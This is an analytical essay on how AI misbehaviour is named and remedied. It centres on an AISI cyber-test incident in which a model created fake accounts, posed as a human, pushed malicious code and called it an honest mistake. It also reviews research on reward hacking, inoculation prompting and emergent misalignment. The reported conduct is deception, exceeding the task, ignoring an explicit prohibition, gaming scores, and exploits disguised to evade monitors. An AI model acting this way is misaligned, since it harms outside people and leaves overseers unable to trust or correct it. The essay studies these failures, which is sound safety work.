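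Mythos 5 opened an account through the anonymity network Tor, submitted malicious code, and emailed the developers posing as a human user. An outside programmer ran some of the code in isolation and warned the developers. Mythos 5 then made a second account to vouch for the first. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to fix it, and tried to put the malicious code back. The developers never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

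XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attempted the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs where it received the flawed instructions. Each time, it broke a stated rule by trying the route the test's designers had wanted it to take.

Journalists mostly made the models the subject of their sentences. A headline in Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* mentions the institute only as the tester, and Scientific American put the headline "AI agents went 'rogue' again" on Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The Record stressed that the agent did all this "without human instruction". Nobody told it to deceive anyone, but people had told it to get the data and had wrongly told it not to use the intended route.

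The programmer Willison (2026) wrote instead that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". This reverses the usual headline, and without "accidentally" it would suggest that AISI meant to attack them. Willison's wording directly raises the questions of what AISI had a duty to do and what it could have foreseen, but it is less helpful for explaining why 17 of the 19 actions came from one model.

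The maintainer could also have become an example of Elish's crumple zone. AISI admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had made the difference between failure and success. If the maintainer had approved the code, people might well have asked why they hadn't read it properly, even though they had never agreed to be part of a test.

### Two accounts of the same conduct

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on October 23, 2026. AISI had already said in its August report that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, which put the emphasis on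 testing, AISI's job.

In October the emphasis was on the model. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, looked at how far Mythos 5 had failed to act as intended, while repeating that a test environment must prevent harm however the models behave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) deals with the same question. Taken with AISI's August report, the two accounts divide the causes like this:

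| Cause | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Pursued its goal persistently; gave bad reasons for treating real people as simulated; showed signs of "motivated reasoning" | Showed "a severe form of dishonesty"; overstepped its task; may have had a kind of "momentum" once it began attacking |
| The test conditions | Open internet; filters off; faulty instructions in some runs; no monitoring built for the test; no explicit ban on deceiving people | Open internet; safeguards off; faulty instructions that made success within the rules "very difficult, if not impossible" |
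| The training | May have favoured finishing tasks over sound reasoning; may have carried over poorly to long tasks | Better alignment training may help to explain why newer models attacked less |

Anthropic's phrase is the harshest in the table, and Anthropic applied it to its own product, so it is unlikely to be an attempt to escape responsibility. Nissenbaum's worry about blaming the computer applies best when someone uses a machine that others built, as AISI did here, but AISI had already published a list of its own mistakes.

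Whether "dishonesty" is accurate depends partly on whether Mythos 5 thought the developers were real people. Its messages could help only if someone believed something false, so they are much better evidence of deception than a dungeon game player that happens to fool a success check. But bluffing in poker isn't dishonest, because everyone at the table has agreed to the game. If Mythos 5 had good reason to think the developers were characters in the exercise, its emails would be closer to a bluff.

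Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took the run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had the model summarise its work so far, as agents routinely do on long tasks. The summary called real people "personas", so the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and either let Mythos 5 carry on with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

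With about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

The last result counts against both the model and the test. Continuing after an explicit prohibition, even 12 percent of the time, is alarming. But a plain instruction did far more to stop the model than all the evidence about who the maintainer was, and the original test had no instruction against deceiving people. AISI explained that one hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. AISI could have told the agents to leave outsiders alone, even though nobody could have prohibited this particular attack in advance.

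The timing of the replays probably explains much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's own results, as Bot Mutiny reports them, and AISI's. When Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, but only 13 percent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might get hurt. When the replays started in the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped only 2 percent of the time, and 5 percent when the edited record showed that the developers were real. AISI also started late, when the code was almost ready to submit. Considering the harm seems to have influenced Mythos 5 before it committed to a plan, but very little afterwards.

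### "Motivated reasoning"

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. It also argued that a serious exercise would never direct anyone to attack a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. Mythos 5 was assuming that the exercise had directed it to the project, but it had found the project by searching GitHub.

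The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning", for two reasons. Mythos 5 argued badly more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain it. And all its bad arguments supported the conclusion that let it carry on.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. The maintainer really was human, so the only wrong answer a model could reach through bad reasoning was "simulated". Bad arguments for "human" would have been evidence against this reason, but they are easier to overlook because that answer was true. A fairer test would repeat the questions with a simulated maintainer, where carrying on would be harmless, and see which answer the bad arguments supported.

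"Motivated" also suggests that the model wanted something and bent its reasoning to get it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whichever conclusions help to complete a task, whether or not the evidence supports them. They say their evidence is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, training produced the bias through blind search, and "motivated reasoning" describes the result. Both descriptions could be true, but someone who reads only the phrase "motivated reasoning" may not think to ask what Anthropic rewarded.

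### More than the whole

The replay figures can be used to test the fixed-sum picture. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, and newer Anthropic models did so in 0 to 13 percent. Using one of the newer models would therefore have cut the rate by at least 70 percentage points, preventing at least 84 percent of the attacks. Removing internet access would have prevented 100 percent, because no model could then have reached the developers. The two reductions add up to at least 184 percent.

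They show why the causes can't be shares of a fixed total, though they don't measure blame. Fixing either cause would nearly have been enough to prevent the harm, so pointing to one barely reduces the importance of the other. Anthropic can accept that Mythos 5 was badly disposed, and AISI can admit to the open connection, without either excusing the other.

The 84 percent figure is the less reliable of the two. Anthropic ran the newer models on a record that Mythos 5 had produced, and acknowledged that such comparisons have limits. The newer models may also have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. In a separate AISI evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than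 Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs.

The two organisations disagree most on this point. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. Anthropic would deserve credit if its training made the difference, but much less if the models were reacting to the evaluation. The models' stated reasons for holding back offer some evidence. Opus 5.5's were mainly that the attack was harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5's were mainly practical obstacles, such as a GitHub sign-up puzzle it couldn't get past.

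## Whether the wording changes the remedies

After the GitHub incident, AISI could redesign its test and Anthropic could retrain its model. Most exploits leave people with a similar choice of repairs, and a name that brings one repair to mind could lead them to neglect a better one. Each of the four names has a natural partner:

| Name | Repair it suggests | For the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Penalise or retrain the system | Take away points for circling |
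| Specification gaming | Close the loophole | Stop the three targets from reappearing |
| Misspecification | Write a better reward | Reward progress along the course |
| Goodhart's law | Optimise less | Stop training before the boat finds the lagoon |

For a system as simple as the boat, penalising it is almost the same as rewriting its reward. Taking away points for circling changes the reward function, and the learning algorithm only receives a lower number. Penalties become a separate remedy when they depend on detecting the behaviour, as they can with language models.

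### The repairs researchers propose

The term "specification gaming" is partly tied to one remedy, changing the specification. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, writes that people typically deal with specification gaming by refining the specification. The title of a 2026 paper by Azarbal and colleagues, *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming without modifying the specification*, suggests that readers expect this remedy, since there would otherwise be no point in mentioning that the specification stays the same.

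Azarbal's team changed the prompts instead. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this method, a model first answers prompts that discourage misbehaviour. Developers then train the model on those answers as if the prompts had permitted misbehaviour, so it learns to behave well even when its instructions would let it misbehave.

Other terms also appear with unexpected remedies. Pan and colleagues put "misspecification" in their title but proposed detectors for suspicious policies. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), write about reward hacking but propose a refined way of optimising less. They use regularisation, penalising a policy for straying from a reference policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward.

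The choice of penalty matters. Suppose a reference boat idles 49 percent of the time, races 50 percent and circles 1 percent, for the same invented payoffs as before: 0, 100 and 120 points, with true value only for racing. Points and true value then have a correlation of about 0.97, yet the policy with the most points is to circle. Developers of language models usually base the penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the χ² divergence, which for a single choice between actions a is

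χ² = Σ π(a)² / π_ref(a) − 1

A boat that always races has a χ² divergence of 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, and one that always circles has 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The Kullback-Leibler divergences are about 0.7 and 4.6. If each unit of divergence costs one point, racing scores 99 and circling 21 under the χ² penalty, but under the Kullback-Leibler penalty circling leads by about 115 to 99. A heavier Kullback-Leibler penalty would also put racing ahead, but χ² rises much more steeply for behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows, where nobody has checked the proxy.

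Parris discusses Goodhart's law, reward hacking and specification gaming together, deliberately avoids explanations that involve deception or agency, and proposes a single remedy. It would keep different kinds of human dissatisfaction in separate reward channels, so that training doesn't treat a false answer like a badly formatted one. Parris presents this as an untested idea.

A name therefore doesn't determine the remedy. But these few papers can't show how often a name influences what researchers try first, and published papers rarely mention remedies that nobody considered.

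### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments on metaphor give more direct evidence about whether wording affects the solutions people choose. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or virus in a city. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and cage or kill it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading.

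The researchers then gave 485 students a report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. The statistics were identical, but one version described crime as a beast and the other as a virus. Readers of the beast version were more likely to favour catching and jailing criminals, and readers of the virus version were more likely to favour reforms such as reducing poverty and improving education.

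In a second experiment, changing a single word was enough to change the remedies participants proposed. The difference disappeared when participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, so the word apparently affected them only when it described crime. In two further experiments, participants chose which aspect of the problem to investigate, and the metaphor influenced their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Most participants who said what had influenced them cited the statistics. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the metaphor also affected people who chose from a list of solutions, and that very few of them thought it had mattered.

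*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) describes four experiments in which Gerard Steen and colleagues failed to find the effect. They added a version of the report with no metaphor, and in two experiments they also measured people's preferences beforehand. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies. They ran new surveys to check what people now thought of the possible solutions, and again found an effect of the metaphor. The reply is reasonable, because a word can't move many people towards a solution that nearly all of them already favour. But if the effect depends so much on the materials, we can't expect it to carry over to another subject at the same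 strength.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI researchers. It would be easy to show each researcher the same record of the boat's behaviour under one of the four names and ask which repair they would try first. As with blame, the wording would probably affect researchers less than other readers. But if researchers believed the name made no difference to them, that would be weak evidence, since the readers in the crime experiments believed the same.

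### Penalising the exploit or repairing the score

If developers notice during training that a language model is exploiting a fault in the scoring program, they could have another model monitor its work and subtract reward whenever the monitor detects an exploit. METR calls this tempting but warns that it also rewards exploits the monitor can't detect. METR suggests instead using the monitor only to find the fault, and then repairing the scoring program.

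Some invented numbers show the difference. An honest attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time and earns 1 point when it does. An exploit always earns 1 point unless the monitor catches it, in which case it earns −1. The monitor catches 90 percent of obvious exploits and 10 percent of disguised ones. The average rewards are:

| Response | Honest attempt | Obvious exploit | Disguised exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
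| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalise what the monitor catches | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Repair the fault | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, the obvious exploit scores lowest, but the disguised one still scores higher than honest work, so training would favour it. Blind search can produce this result without any intent to hide anything.

A harsher penalty, of more than 6 points for each caught exploit, would make honest attempts earn the most on average. But if the monitor catches only 1 percent of disguised exploits, the penalty would have to exceed 69 points. A monitor also flags some honest work by mistake. METR's detection methods had so many false positives that people had to review whatever they flagged.

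The last row of the table assumes that the obvious and disguised exploits depend on the same fault. If a disguised exploit depended on a different fault, it would keep earning 1 point, and nobody would know to repair that fault. Repairs therefore also leave behind the exploits that are hardest to notice, though they do remove the faults that someone has found.

METR has another reason to be cautious about penalizing exploits. Its researchers easily spotted o3's exploits because o3 described them openly, and they regard such visible exploits as a useful warning. If the exploits disappeared after penalties, developers would have to look harder to learn whether the model had stopped cheating or was cheating more subtly. METR cites work by OpenAI in which training against exploits sometimes led to cheating that was harder for the monitor to detect.

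METR freely calls o3's behaviour cheating, but it recommends fixing the developers' own scoring program. This is probably the clearest case of an accusing word being used alongside a remedy that punishes nobody.

### Teaching the model reasons

Fixing the score can't help when the score didn't cause the problem, as when GPT-4o-mini wrote more special cases after training on honest answers. In such cases, developers can try to change the model's general dispositions instead. The word "cheat" also suggests this remedy, because people often treat cheating as a character flaw.

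Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide evidence that it can work, though they studied graver conduct than exploiting a test. In their fictional scenarios, a Claude model could pursue its goal through blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different material, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

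| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 3% |
| The same with more material (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct helped much less than examples that also explained the conduct. The advice was the most efficient material, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19 percent.

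Training on near-copies of the test improved the test results without reducing misconduct in a separate automated audit. Developers therefore lost a warning sign and gained little, a drawback that resembles METR's worry about penalties. The model trained on advice did better in the audit as well.

None of this would have helped with the boat, which couldn't learn from an explanation. The remedy depends on what the system can learn, and "reward hacking" covers systems that differ enormously in this respect. Kutasov and colleagues also didn't measure whether their training reduces exploits of scoring programs. Preventing those exploits may require separate training.

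They also found that the model misbehaved much more in one scenario when the prompt called the AI by a name other than Claude. Wording can therefore affect how the model behaves as well as which remedy the researcher chooses.

### Telling the model that an exploit is allowed

"Emergent misalignment" occurs when training on a narrow kind of misconduct leads to misconduct elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in models that had learned to exploit coding tasks. The models sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users, among other things. The proposed explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate reward hacking with bad behaviour in general, so reinforcing one strengthens the other.

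If so, breaking the association might help. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that the exploit is allowed, then leave that statement out when they later use the model. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that this reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. Anthropic describes the technique as an alternative to improving oversight, which can be difficult or expensive.

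In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The prompt always described two "reward hacks": ending the program before the tests ran, and writing in the expected answers. In some runs, they also told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. In others, they asked it to hack whenever it could, to help find weaknesses, and called this "helpful, aligned behavior".

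By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so in nearly 100 percent of attempts, whether or not the prompts permitted it. Those that hacked without permission also behaved worse on unrelated tests, such as one that gave them a chance to frame a colleague, while those that had permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. The prompts limited the spread of misconduct but didn't stop the hacking, so a developer who wants working code still has to repair the tests that the models exploited.

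Suppressing a bad behavior doesn't teach a model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation prompting rarely led models to correct users' false claims about greatest common divisors.

The protection from inoculation can depend heavily on the prompt the model is given later. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 percent of the time. When tested with the prompt, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often led them to do so.

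These experiments trained models to copy prewritten answers, whereas MacDiarmid's models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Both differences seem to help. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the original inoculation prompt later produced misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4 percent, in an earlier version without it, to 3.1 percent.

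### Permission or connotation

Inoculation might work because it gives permission, or because it removes the bad connotation of "hacking". All of Jose and Stastny's prompts contained the word, but only those that didn't give permission led to wider misconduct, which is evidence against the idea that the word alone caused the misconduct.

They also tried to change the connotation directly by training the model, before the reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. One retold the boat story under the headline "When We Learned to Love the Hack". The model's responses came to favor reward hacking, even in debate with another model that argued against it, and they approved of the model's own exploits.

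The model that had read the documents still became broadly misaligned once it learned to hack. On a combined measure of misconduct, four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Permission in the prompt still helped the model that had read them, though one of the two statements worked unreliably.

The documents may have changed only what the model said about hacking, so this result favors permission less clearly than it seems to. Jose and Stastny suspect that the model kept the older association, which it had learned from far more text. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an act is right. Learning to hack then made the model's ethical answers more consequentialist, which hadn't happened without the documents. The associations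 of "reward hacking" can therefore affect what else a model learns, even if a few hundred million tokens of praise didn't undo the bad ones.

Other evidence, which doesn't involve the word "hack", also suggests that permission matters. Models trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for often become misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues recount that models trained on the same code didn't show this in standard tests if the user in the training data had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on security. The protection was again incomplete, since GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the test questions also mentioned teaching.

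Yet permission can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also reduces misalignment from insecure code, though it permits nothing and has very negative connotations. Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a simpler experiment in which the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", which describes something that needs no permission, the model learned to use capitals but went on answering in English.

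In the comments on *Inoculation prompting*, a member of another team that developed the technique says the team first thought it worked by making the instructions agree with the behaviour. The researcher now thinks the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training need not strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

The learning step for the two-option boat roughly illustrates how this could work. Circling started with a probability of one half, and the step raised its preference by 0.5. If a prompt had already made circling 95 percent likely, the same step would have added only 0.05. Permission would then be one of several ways to make the exploit likely in advance. This also fits the researcher Mallen's point that models trained on ready-made answers need quite specific prompts, since a vague prompt might make a different exploit likely from the one in the answers.

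Any fixed training prompt may reduce unwanted behaviour, whatever it says, because the model may learn to misbehave only when that prompt is present. Riché and Warncke tested this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), using irrelevant prompts such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. Some, but not all, of these prompts also reduced unwanted behaviour. When they reworded the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways, so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed phrase, it often lost much of its effect. They used smaller models and only one run for each result.

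The meaning of a prompt also seems to matter. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts describing the unwanted trait worked better than placebo prompts. Strong versions of these prompts reduced misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) comes closest to comparing wordings directly. The researchers, at AISI, trained Olmo-7B, a small open model, with six variants of the prompt, including ones that asked it to hack, said hacking was okay, told it not to hack, and called hacking misaligned. The model learned to exploit the tests under all six, soonest when the prompt encouraged it. On the two evaluations that showed the most misconduct, the rates were highest with the prompts that allowed hacking, the reverse of Anthropic's result.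 But each variant had only one run, and one of the researchers agreed in a comment that the uncertainty was too large to conclude much.

Those six prompts varied what the model was told about hacking. To separate the effect of permission from the effect of a word's connotations, researchers would also have to vary the word. For example, they could give the model the same permission to "reward hack", to "cheat" and to "use a shortcut", with several runs of each.
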